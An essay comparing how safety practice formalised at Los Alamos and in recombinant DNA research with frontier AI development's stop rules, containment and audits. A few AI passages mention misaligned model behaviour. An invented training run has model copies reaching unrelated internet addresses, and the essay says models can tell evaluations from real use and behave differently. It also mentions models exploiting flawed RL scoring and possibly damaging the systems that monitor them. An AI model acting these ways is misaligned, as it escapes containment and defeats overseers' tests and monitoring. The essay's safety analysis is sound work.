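# How safety practice in frontier AI development moves from individual judgement to formal programmes

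## Informal and formal safety practice, and how a frontier model is made

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models of their time. Their safety practice is everything they do to keep that work from causing serious harm, ranging from one engineer's decision to pause an experiment to company-wide rules, technical barriers and outside checks. New high-hazard technologies have usually begun with a few experts deciding for themselves what was safe. Written rules came later, and funded safety organisations later still, often after an accident. Nuclear experiments and genetic engineering went through the early part of this change in the twentieth century, and nuclear power companies, navies and air forces the later part. AI developers are now partway through the same change.

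### Three stages of safety practice

In the informal phase, the people doing hazardous work decide case by case what is safe, with few binding written rules. A written procedure sets out what must happen, who does it and in what order. A safety programme is a funded organisation that combines procedures with engineered barriers, checks, records and people with the power to stop work.

Suppose a developer is training a model to repair faults in software. The model works on thousands of tasks at once, day and night for weeks, and it can run code on the company's machines. At three in the morning, an engineer sees in the logs that some copies of the model are trying to reach internet addresses unrelated to their tasks. The company has no rule for this, and she is the only person awake who understands the logs, so she decides what to do. She may well decide correctly, but she knows that a halt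 would idle expensive hardware, that her manager wants results by Friday, and that the last odd thing in the logs turned out to be a harmless bug. She lets the run continue and leaves a note for the morning. A colleague on the next shift might have stopped it, and the company has no standard for judging either decision.

After an argument about that night, the managers write a stop rule, a condition set in advance under which work must halt. If any copy of the model tries to reach an address outside an approved list, the engineer on call must pause the run within fifteen minutes, and only the head of security may restart it. The managers have now decided when to pause a run before they know whose deadline it will hurt. The rule still depends on somebody reading the logs, and on a pause command that perhaps nobody has ever tried on a run of this size.

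In the third stage, the company builds the rule into its equipment. A network barrier blocks the connection, and monitoring software pauses the run and saves the model's state so that a restart loses little work. Once a month, staff plant a fake violation to test whether the stop works. Reviewers who do not report to the head of research read the record of every stop and exemption. People still need to use judgement to choose the approved list and to deal with events that nobody foresaw. Frequent false alarms also tempt engineers to loosen the trigger for the automatic stop, and people who trust it may no longer read the logs.

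Mature programmes also set a numerical limit on the risk they accept. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of civil aviation, where the US regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They found no AI developer that had explicitly set such a limit. They propose that developers measure both how dangerous a model's abilities are and how well its safeguards work. When the measured danger passes a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, development stops until they do. The framework also calls for a named person responsible for each risk, a board that oversees senior managers' decisions about risk, and an audit function independent enough to challenge them. Some industries also use a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system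 is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

### Why hazardous work starts informally

The simplest reason safety practice starts out informal is that nobody yet knows what to write down. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), a study of flight operations on US aircraft carriers, describes the Navy's written guidelines as "the book of historical errors". The guidelines ruled out actions that had already ended badly and gave little help with doing the job well. A field that has had no accidents has little to put in such a book. It also has few experts, so the people best able to write a rule, or to check whether others follow it, are usually the ones doing the experiments. And early on the rewards go to whoever gets a result first, while following a rule takes time every working day and helps on very few of them.

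The carriers also show the strengths of informal practice. After 1946 the Navy replaced straight flight decks with angled ones, propeller aircraft with jets, and older landing methods with new optical and radar systems. Rochlin and his co-authors report that no books existed on how to fit the new hardware into existing routines. Crews worked it out at sea and wrote little of it down. Skilled crews could adjust faster than manuals could be revised, and much of what they learned was how hundreds of tasks fitted together, which the manuals rarely covered.

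Learning this way requires errors small enough to survive and enough time for the crew to make them. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation period by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to people and equipment in the exercise that followed. A laboratory cannot count on learning this way if its first serious error could be its worst, however good its staff are.

### How organisations with rules still fail

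Writing rules early and following them is not enough, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle Challenger shows. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Rubber seals in its booster rockets, called O-rings, had failed in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken the rules, but as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the archives showed that NASA had a clear decision process and consistently followed it. Engineers could examine the seals only after a flight. They found damage, made a repair, and the next shuttle came back. In a passage of her book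 that appears in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan writes that engineers and managers together came to understand the problem in a way that let them carry on despite repeated evidence of trouble.

She calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a rule or design standard because earlier departures caused no harm. In the invented training run, it would begin when the tenth stray connection proved as harmless as the first nine and someone added the address to the approved list. Allowing people to object is not enough to prevent it, since the Thiokol engineers did object. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies accident research to AI, says the outcome depends on whether an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a given concern as decisive or argues the matter afresh each time. A stop rule makes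 that agreement in advance. The Thiokol engineers had to persuade NASA's managers that the launch was unsafe, and they had too little data to do so. A firm temperature limit would have put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch.

Charles Perrow is more pessimistic in *Accidents, Normal*. His theory, which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that designers and operators did not anticipate. In a tightly coupled system, there is so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can understand it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can take the class if a teacher falls ill. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow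 argues that some accidents are inevitable in such a system, though they may be very rare, and that added safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact. Where the possible losses are large enough, he thinks society should abandon, shrink or redesign the system.

Perrow's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. He says that preventable failures of single components are far more common than true system accidents, and he counts Challenger, Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical disaster as avoidable. He also describes a dilemma that applies to any stop rule. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, where people can see the whole system, but complexity requires the operators nearest the fault to decide, because they may be the only ones who understand it. He doubts that an organisation can do both at once.

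The research on high-reliability organisations began as a reply to Perrow. Researchers looked for groups that did dangerous work under time pressure and seldom had serious accidents, and asked what those groups did differently. Aircraft carriers were the hardest case they studied, with a crew that turned over almost completely every forty months or so. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin's team found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to suspend operations at once if he saw danger, and nobody punished him if he turned out to be wrong. This is at least a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma. Researchers in this school also think that front-line workers must sometimes get round a foolish rule, which sounds uncomfortably close to what Vaughan warned about. The two positions are easier to reconcile given that the sailor's discretion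 was to stop operations, whereas people at NASA used theirs to keep flying.

It is unclear how much the carriers prove. The original researchers studied subunits of larger organisations, and a chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* concedes that these were not necessarily representative of the whole. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, who are safety engineers and organisation researchers, raises a more serious objection. It faults both Perrow and the reliability researchers for treating coupling as a fixed property of an industry. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous category, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airlines crash very rarely. The reliability researchers had studied systems that engineers had deliberately made loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft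 far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it matters, and carriers in peacetime can delay or divert incoming planes.

Leveson and colleagues seem right about this, and Perrow concedes much of it. He too writes that separation rules made air traffic control less tightly coupled, and that most systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have since become less so. Whether accidents are inevitable therefore depends a good deal on design. AI training has a lot of slack, because an engineer can pause a run and the computers stop, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown. Much of that slack disappears once the model can act on systems outside the company, because pausing the run does not recall a message or undo a break-in.

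### From pre-training to release

A frontier model passes through roughly five stages: pre-training, reinforcement learning, evaluation, internal deployment and release. These stages overlap, since developers test half-finished versions and staff may use one version while training continues on the next. Developers build the model using deep learning, in which software adjusts a very large network of numbers, called weights, until it captures patterns in a mass of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Engineers deciding whether to halt a training run therefore know roughly how much money each lost day would cost.

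In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns to predict text and other data. It has no tools at this stage and can do little by itself. The things that can go wrong are mostly invisible. The model may pick up knowledge that nobody set out to teach it, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and an intruder could copy the weights and keep them permanently. Campos and his co-authors argue that developers should do most of their risk analysis before the final training run starts. Developers can work out in advance how a model might cause harm, how much risk is tolerable and which safeguards they will probably need. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for surprises have to wait until the model exists.

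The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. RL is part of post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mainly from larger models and more data. Mathematics, programming, natural science and autonomous operation have improved most, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RL also creates hazards. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task. A model learning to work as an AI agent, meaning one that takes actions through tools, also has to take actions during training. It runs code and sometimes opens web pages, in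 thousands of parallel attempts, before anyone has measured what it can do. Safety then depends on containment, the barriers that keep those actions inside the work area.

During evaluation, staff and sometimes outside testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves. They may compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. Tests can miss an ability, and they have lately become harder to trust because some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Testing can also be dangerous. To learn whether a model can break into computers, testers have to give it computers to attack, and they often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. A leak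 in the test environment could then expose the outside world to the model without those safeguards. Even a model that passes its tests may be part of an unsafe system, because, as Kroll and colleagues stress, accidents can happen when every component works to specification.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff, before or without public release. Employees may let it write software, search company files or run experiments, with permissions that no customer would get. A model that behaves badly here could damage the systems that monitor it or train its successor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that harm can arise from a model that a company never releases, and they want auditors to examine internal use and how the company makes safety decisions. They found that most outside assessments rely on public information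 and public products. When a developer gives outsiders deeper access, it can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what they publish.

Once a model is released to customers, misuse by strangers becomes a large part of the risk. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers as adopting defence-in-depth, which means combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does not defeat them all. A rule that applies only at release comes too late to cover the RL run, the hacking tests and the months of staff use, and the filters that a developer builds for its public product may not be running during any of them. Companies may still be tempted to tie their rules to release, because it is the decision that outsiders can most easily see.

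## Hand-run plutonium experiments at Los Alamos, 1945 to 1946

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, moved out of the informal phase in less than two years. In August 1945 its physicists were stacking heavy bricks around plutonium by hand. Two of them, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died of radiation from the same plutonium core, nine months apart. By April 1947 the laboratory was running such experiments from a control room a quarter of a mile away.

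### What the experiments measured

When a neutron splits a plutonium atom, the atom releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape and some split further atoms. An assembly is critical when each fission causes, on average, exactly one more, so the chain reaction sustains itself. Weapon designers needed to know how much plutonium would make an assembly critical inside different reflectors, which are layers of material that send escaping neutrons back. They could not simply calculate the answer because, as Malenfant notes in *Criticality Safety*, the physicists of 1945 had slide rules and poor data on fission by fast neutrons.

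To find out, an experimenter put a neutron source next to the plutonium, added reflector a piece at a time and watched the neutron counters. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. One fission started by the source leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. As long as k is below 1, the series 1 + k + k² + … has a finite sum:

M = 1/(1 − k)

The multiplication, M, is the factor by which the assembly increases the neutrons from the source. M is 10 when k is 0.90, 20 when k is 0.95 and 100 when k is 0.99. A brick that adds 0.01 to k raises M from 10 to about 11 if k was 0.90, but makes the assembly critical if k was 0.99. Careful experimenters plot 1/M, which falls from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.01 over the same range, and extend the line to zero to estimate how much more material would reach criticality. The estimate improves as the line nears zero, so they have a reason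 to bring the assembly a little closer to criticality.

At k = 1 the formula breaks down, because the reaction no longer needs the source. In plutonium, about 0.2 per cent of the neutrons from fission emerge late, some of them by many seconds. While k is between 1 and roughly 1.002, the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to grow, and it may grow slowly enough for a person to pull something away. Above that, the neutrons that emerge at once can drive the growth alone. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes a 1957 accident with a bare uranium sphere in which the power grew by a factor of about 2.7 every 4.7 microseconds. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, which is more than 40,000 times as long. The burst ends long before then, because the metal heats up, expands and lets more neutrons escape. But anyone standing beside it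 has already been irradiated, and pulling the assembly apart only prevents a further dose.

Experimenters worked by hand because their hands were quick, adaptable and available, and the bomb project was in a hurry. They also liked to see things at first hand. *Principles of Safety* (Reider, 1973), written when Reider was safety director at Los Alamos, places both fatal accidents in a long tradition of scientists taking unnecessary risks to enjoy direct observation.

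The laboratory used committee review and shielding for an experiment designed to go past critical, even though it relied on the experimenter's grip in those meant to stop just short of it. Early in 1945 the physicist Otto Frisch built a machine that dropped a slug of uranium through a ring of uranium compound, so that the two were briefly well past critical. A safety committee that included Enrico Fermi and Richard Feynman considered the plan, and Feynman compared it to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon. The operators stood behind concrete blocks and released the slug with a cord. Daghlian and Slotin both worked on the "Dragon" experiment.

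### Harry Daghlian, 21 August 1945

A week after Japan announced its surrender, Daghlian came in at night to finish an experiment from earlier in the day. The only other person there was a security guard, who was not watching. The core was a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere in two nickel-coated halves, and he was building a reflector around it from 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks.

He was moving the last brick over the top when the counters showed that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. As he drew his hand back, the brick slipped and fell onto the centre of the stack. He pushed it off and took the rest apart. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate his dose at 510 rem, in a range that kills about half of untreated people. He died 28 days later. The guard received about 50 rem.

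The counters had worked, and Daghlian had heeded them, but the brick was already above the core. Earlier incidents had also given warning. The Dragon had twice produced larger bursts than its operators expected, and in June 1945 an assembly of uranium cubes in water had gone critical by accident. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, found that the experiments had become more sophisticated but saw no evidence that anyone had codified procedures for them. He notes one new procedure after Daghlian's death, a ban on doing hazardous experiments alone. The laboratory seems to have adopted this rule because of Daghlian's accident, so it is hard to accuse him of breaking it.

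### Louis Slotin, 21 May 1946

Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room, described Slotin's accident a week later in a memo to Darol Froman, the laboratory's deputy director. Schreiber and a colleague, Perlman, had gone to Pajarito Canyon, where the experiments now took place, to check plutonium cores and other parts for the coming Crossroads bomb tests. Another physicist, Alvin Graves, who was to run experiments while Slotin was away, asked him to demonstrate a critical assembly. Slotin said he did not have the right materials. Then he remembered the cores Schreiber had come to check, and said he would do the demonstration "in about two minutes" with a beryllium reflector.

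Schreiber answered that he would leave if it was going to take two minutes, but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. He wrote that he did not mean this seriously, because everyone trusted Slotin's ability and judgement.

Slotin put the core in the lower beryllium shell and began to lower the upper shell over it, with his left thumb in a hole at the top. One edge of the upper shell touched the lower one, and the opposite edge, according to McLaughlin's review, rested on the tip of a screwdriver. Graves stood behind him. Three other staff members and a security guard were around the table, and Schreiber and Perlman were working at a bench some fifteen feet away. Schreiber expected Slotin to approach criticality slowly and planned to turn round when it became interesting. After two or three minutes, a noise or a sudden movement made him look. He saw a blue flash around the beryllium, felt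 a wave of heat and saw Slotin flip the upper shell off.

Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The other seven received between 37 and 360 rem. Their response to the accident looks improvised. Slotin called an ambulance and sketched where each person had been standing. About five minutes later, at his suggestion, Schreiber carried a handful of film badges back into the room and laid them on the reflector while his radiation meter read off the scale.

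Schreiber thought that the group had nominally complied with the existing rules. The monitors were running, enough observers were present and had agreed to the procedure by saying nothing, and Slotin had provided wedges to catch the shell if it slipped. The wedges are hard to reconcile with the screwdriver described in later accounts, and Schreiber had only glanced over at intervals. In either version, the gap depended on a single object staying in place.

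Malenfant, who wrote up the accidents in 1996 as a mock modern incident report, is much harsher. He describes an experiment done on the spur of the moment in a cluttered room, with no plan or record and several people present who had no part in it, and he calls the managers negligent for learning so little from the earlier accidents. He had fifty years of hindsight, but Schreiber's memo supports much of his criticism. Schreiber wrote that Slotin worked too fast, that he should have rehearsed without plutonium, and that only those involved should have stayed. The observers had relied on Slotin's record, an early case of what Vaughan would call the normalisation of deviance. Schreiber himself had assumed that Slotin "had done this before and knew how far he could go safely".

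### Why hand assembly ended after Slotin's death

Hugh Paxton, who spent decades at the Pajarito site, writes in *Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* (1978) that Daghlian's death changed little because the laboratory urgently needed the assemblies. It continued to do them by hand and outlawed the practice only after Slotin's accident. The laboratory already wanted a facility for remote experiments, and Slotin's death made the need pressing.

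The two accidents probably also invited different explanations. Daghlian had been alone at night and had taken his stack apart, so investigators could not reconstruct it reliably. The obvious fault was working alone, which the laboratory forbade. Slotin had his accident in the afternoon with seven people in the room, and his colleagues considered him expert. The other people's presence did not keep the shell from slipping, and it meant that more people were irradiated. After that it was much harder to argue that a more careful person, or one more observer, would have been enough to prevent an accident.

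Froman suspended hand assembly until the laboratory had a place to do it by remote control. Schreiber's memo had recommended remote control wherever feasible, but with reservations. He pointed out that none of the automatic safety devices he had seen at Los Alamos could have acted in time, and that a remotely assembled core might cause a real explosion unless the machine could separate the parts very quickly, as Slotin had done by hand.

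He doubted that new rules alone would prevent accidents. He wanted a constant effort to keep people aware of the danger, and thought that anyone who stopped being nervous should move to another job. He didn't want new assemblies "run through before lunch". Each should have a detailed plan, sent well in advance to several people, any of whom could veto it. He also wanted observers to be responsible for stopping anything they considered hazardous.

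### Remote operation, and what it could not prevent

The laboratory adopted much of this. According to *A History of Critical Experiments at Pajarito Site* (Paxton, 1983), staff had to write a detailed procedure for every experiment and get managers to approve it. One person monitored safety, and any member of the crew could stop the work, as sailors could on aircraft carriers. The designers chose distance and simple machines over thick-walled cells and complex robots. They relied on gravity as the safest way to pull an assembly apart because it needs no power supply. One early machine, the Bomb Mockup, separated automatically if the neutron count rose too high. Staff still made some measurements by hand, but only at low multiplication.

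Remote work began in April 1947 with tests that stayed below critical. The first remote critical assembly, Topsy, ran about eighteen months later. Paxton reports that over 35 years, critical-assembly work caused no death or disabling injury from radiation.

That could have been luck, or a result of doing fewer risky things. The accident record makes luck a poor explanation, because accidents went on happening. McLaughlin's review lists eight more accidental bursts in Los Alamos experiments and reactors between 1949 and 1962. Some were much larger than the ones that killed Daghlian and Slotin, as these figures from the review show:

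| Accident | Where people were | Fissions | Radiation doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daghlian, 1945 | Hands on the assembly | About 10 million billion | 510 rem, fatal; guard about 50 rem |
| Slotin, 1946 | Hands on the assembly | About 3 million billion | 2,100 rem, fatal; seven others 37 to 360 rem |
| Uranium cylinders in water, 1951 | Remote | About 100 million billion | None |
| Uranium plates, 1952 | Remote | 15 million billion | None |
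| Lady Godiva uranium sphere, 1957 | Remote, a quarter of a mile away | 120 million billion | None significant |

The 1957 burst produced about forty times as many fissions as Slotin's accident. It warped and badly oxidised the uranium, but the operators were unharmed.

Procedures alone would not have protected people. In 1952 two people independently made the same mistake in a calculation, and the team then loaded too many uranium plates. The regulations required a graph of 1/M, which would have shown the error clearly, but nobody had drawn it. In 1951 the emergency shutdown caused the burst. A fast pneumatic lift was supposed to raise one uranium cylinder out of the water, but the cylinder swung towards its neighbour on the way up. Schreiber was right to worry about the machinery, and Perrow is right that safety devices add new ways to fail. The quarter-mile distance protected people whatever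 the cause of the accident. The review does not give the number of experiments, so we cannot tell from its figures whether the accident rate per experiment fell.

Working at a distance protects experimenters only if they do every dangerous step that way. At Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet weapons laboratory, two experienced specialists stayed on one Friday evening in April 1968 to do a second experiment. Their machine had a separate control room, but they could not lower its upper reflector remotely, so one worked the hoist while the other guided the reflector with both hands. They had left the lower reflector too high after the day's first run and had switched off the instrument that would have warned them. The required third specialist was not in the control room, and they had not told the radiation safety staff that they were working. Investigators noted that both men had theatre tickets for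 that evening. One died after three days and the other after 54. In 1997 an experimenter at Sarov, another Russian weapons laboratory, died after an accident while assembling an experiment by hand. Like Daghlian more than fifty years earlier, he had been working alone, against the rules.

### The 1958 accident in plutonium processing

The Los Alamos reforms covered people who intended to approach criticality. Elsewhere in the laboratory, workers who recovered plutonium from chemical waste were never supposed to come near criticality. They worked within arm's reach of their tanks, usually without special training in the physics. Limits on how much plutonium could be in a tank protected them, but a wrong figure could remove that protection without anyone noticing.

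On 30 December 1958, a plutonium inventory had interrupted the normal flow of material. Workers had washed plutonium-rich solids out of two vessels into a large one, then moved the contents to a steel tank about a metre across. The solutions in that tank normally held less than a tenth of a gram of plutonium per litre, but this time an oily layer floating on the water held about 3.1 kilograms. The layer was 203 millimetres thick, just under the critical thickness of 210. When the operator, Cecil Kelley, started the stirrer and looked in through a sight glass, the blades pushed liquid up the sides and thickened the layer in the middle. The layer went critical within about a second. Further stirring mixed the layers and made the tank safe again, but Kelley had received a dose of about 12,000 rem, plus or minus 50%, to his upper body. He died 36 hours later.

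The laboratory's criticality committee had reviewed the plutonium process area about a month earlier. The laboratory planned to replace the wide tanks with narrow pipes, which let too many neutrons escape for a chain reaction to build up easily. The existing controls had worked for more than seven years, so it judged that they would be adequate for another six to eight months. After Kelley's death, it installed the pipes during a shutdown of about six weeks.

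*Nuclear Safety Guide* (Callihan, Ozeroff and colleagues, 1956), which Paxton co-wrote, had already set out guidance on criticality hazards in August 1956, so lack of knowledge does not explain the delay. The reforms also missed work other than processing. At about the same time, a series of explosions at the laboratory killed six employees. Reider says the most common deficiency behind them was the lack of a proper operating procedure. Critical experiments had required such procedures for a decade.

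Criticality engineers came to rely on the double contingency principle, under which an accident must require at least two unlikely, independent failures together. Daghlian's experiment depended on his grip alone, and Slotin's on the object that held up the shell, so neither would meet the principle. Malenfant applies it to experiments by asking for two independent safety mechanisms, each of which leaves the assembly safe if it breaks.

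Safeguards are harder to keep independent in a working plant. McLaughlin and his co-authors studied 22 criticality accidents in processing plants in four countries, which killed nine people, and found that each accident had several causes. At Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, staff were already working without two of its several safeguards before the shift in which a 1953 accident happened. They were storing solution in two vessels that the procedures required them to keep empty, and they were ignoring the limit of 500 grams of plutonium per vessel. Then someone moved five litres into a third vessel without recording it, and the next planned transfer made that vessel critical.

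Processing accidents happened about once a year in both the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and about once every ten years after the mid-1960s. The review credits narrower vessels, dedicated safety specialists, written standards and more attention from senior managers, though it cannot separate their effects. Soviet plants had used wide vessels almost everywhere to maximise production, but had replaced more than 95 per cent of them by 1968. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last criticality accident in the United States to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999.

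## Recombinant DNA research and its containment rules, 1973 to 1978

Molecular biologists wrote their safety rules before they knew of anyone who had come to harm, whereas Los Alamos banned hand assembly after two deaths. In 1974 some leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for a large share of the country's biomedical research, issued detailed rules on which experiments scientists could do and what containment they had to use.

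### What the technique made possible, and what scientists feared

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes the method for recombining DNA. A researcher extracts DNA from two kinds of cell and adds enzymes that cut it, leaving ends that can rejoin. One of the two DNAs is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its main chromosome. When the researcher mixes the pieces, some of the foreign fragments join the plasmid, which serves as a vector and carries them into a host bacterium. The bacterium then copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. By 1974 scientists had put genes from toads and fruit flies into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), the standard laboratory bacterium.

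Biologists could now make large amounts of a single gene in pure form and study it. They also hoped bacteria would one day make human insulin, growth hormone and other scarce medicines.

The worry was partly about the host, *E. coli*, because many strains live in the human gut and swap DNA with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A laboratory strain carrying a toxin gene or part of a tumour virus might infect a worker and pass the gene on. An escaped bacterium could also keep multiplying, unlike the burst at Los Alamos, which was over in moments.

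Most altered bacteria would probably lose out to their natural relatives, because carrying a gene they do not need slows their growth. NIH gave an example in which altered bacteria start as 90 per cent of a population but grow 10 per cent more slowly than their rivals. They fall to one in a million after 207 generations, which is less than nine days if a generation takes an hour. The argument fails when the new gene helps the bacteria that carry it, as a gene for antibiotic resistance does in a patient taking the antibiotic. Resistance genes had already been spreading between species of bacteria for twenty years without genetic engineering.

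### The voluntary pause of 1974

At first, restraint depended on one scientist talking another out of an experiment. In 1970 Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford University, proposed that his student Janet Mertz join the DNA of a monkey virus, SV40, to that of a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. SV40 causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. It had also reached millions of people through contaminated early polio vaccines, although *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) found no indication that it had made them ill. *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (Cook-Deegan) recounts that Mertz discussed the plan on a course in June 1971 and alarmed the biologist Robert Pollack, who telephoned Berg to dissuade him. The Stanford group dropped the experiment. This was a better outcome than Slotin's colleagues achieved, but it depended on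 Mertz happening to mention the plan to someone who objected.

By 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanley Cohen, of Stanford, had made gene-splicing in bacteria practical. Cohen presented the work that summer at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, where participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute, and Dieter Söll of Yale wrote to the academy on the participants' behalf. In a passage quoted in Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, they warned that the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked the academy to set up a study committee.

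The academy turned to Berg, who published a letter in *Science* in July 1974 with ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), they asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already carry, and linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked for caution, but not a halt, in joining other animal DNA to bacterial carriers. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might mean losing some worthwhile research.

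Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. Cook-Deegan knows of no violation either, though nobody was inspecting laboratories, so an undetected breach is possible. The request was fairly easy to follow because it covered a narrow set of experiments, few laboratories had yet mastered the technique, and the promised meeting was only seven months away. Several signatories were also giving up experiments they could have done themselves.

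### The Asilomar conference, February 1975

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. Most were molecular biologists, but the group included four lawyers and sixteen journalists. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, reports agreement that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers, and that researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. The participants expected these estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted standards to start strict and change as knowledge improved.

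The participants also thought that biologists could build some safety into the organisms. A host bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory, and a vector that cannot move to another host, would limit the damage even if someone spilled a flask. Biologists were still developing such strains. The participants judged that some experiments were too dangerous for any available barrier. Nobody was to clone DNA from highly dangerous microbes or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

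NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules and spent more than a year writing its own. Most of those who wrote to criticise its July 1975 draft thought it too lax. That December the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. In the final guidelines the committee conceded that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon" but not known without better data.

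The NIH guidelines of June 1976 were much stricter than the 1975 Asilomar recommendations. Read literally, the recommendations required only minimal containment for putting a non-cancerous piece of SV40 into an *E. coli* plasmid, while the guidelines required one of the two highest levels. NIH also doubted that voluntary compliance would last, because scientists who ignored the Asilomar recommendations faced no penalty. A grant-holder who broke the new guidelines could lose the grant.

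### How the NIH guidelines worked

The guidelines first listed forbidden experiments. The list kept the Asilomar prohibitions and added others, such as a ban on releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. The advisory committee could make exceptions to the ten-litre limit. For all other experiments, researchers combined a level of physical containment with a level of biological containment.

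The four physical levels, P1 to P4, formed an ascending scale of the kind that Anthropic later borrowed from biosafety for its AI Safety Levels. A P1 laboratory was an ordinary room with open benches, where staff followed standard microbiological practice. At P2, staff restricted entry during experiments and used a ventilated safety cabinet for work that might release many droplets into the air. A P3 laboratory had controlled access and air that flowed inwards from the corridor, and staff handled every open vessel inside a cabinet. A P4 laboratory was a separate building or sealed area with airlocks and showers, where staff reached into gas-tight cabinets through attached gloves.

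The biological containment levels for *E. coli* ran from EK1 to EK3. All used K12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut. K12 can survive passage through the gut, so researchers had to use plasmids that could not transfer themselves to other bacteria. Singer explains that EK1 meant K12 with existing vectors of this kind. EK2 required biologists to disable the host or vector further, for example by making the bacterium sensitive to bile salts, and to show in laboratory tests that the vector's genes almost never survived in ordinary conditions. EK3 also required tests in animals, including humans or other primates. The director of NIH had to certify each EK2 or EK3 combination of host and vector before anyone used it.

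The required levels depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. These are the rules for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher breaks up all of an organism's DNA and puts the mixed fragments into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys and other primates, adult tissue | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
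| Fish, frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates, adult tissue, no potent toxin | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants and simpler organisms, if harmless | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

Experiments with primate DNA required the strictest containment because primate tissue might contain viruses that infect people and primate genes were the most likely to work in a human body. Experiments with DNA from bacteria that already exchanged genes with *E. coli* required the least, because any combination the experiment produced had probably already occurred in nature.

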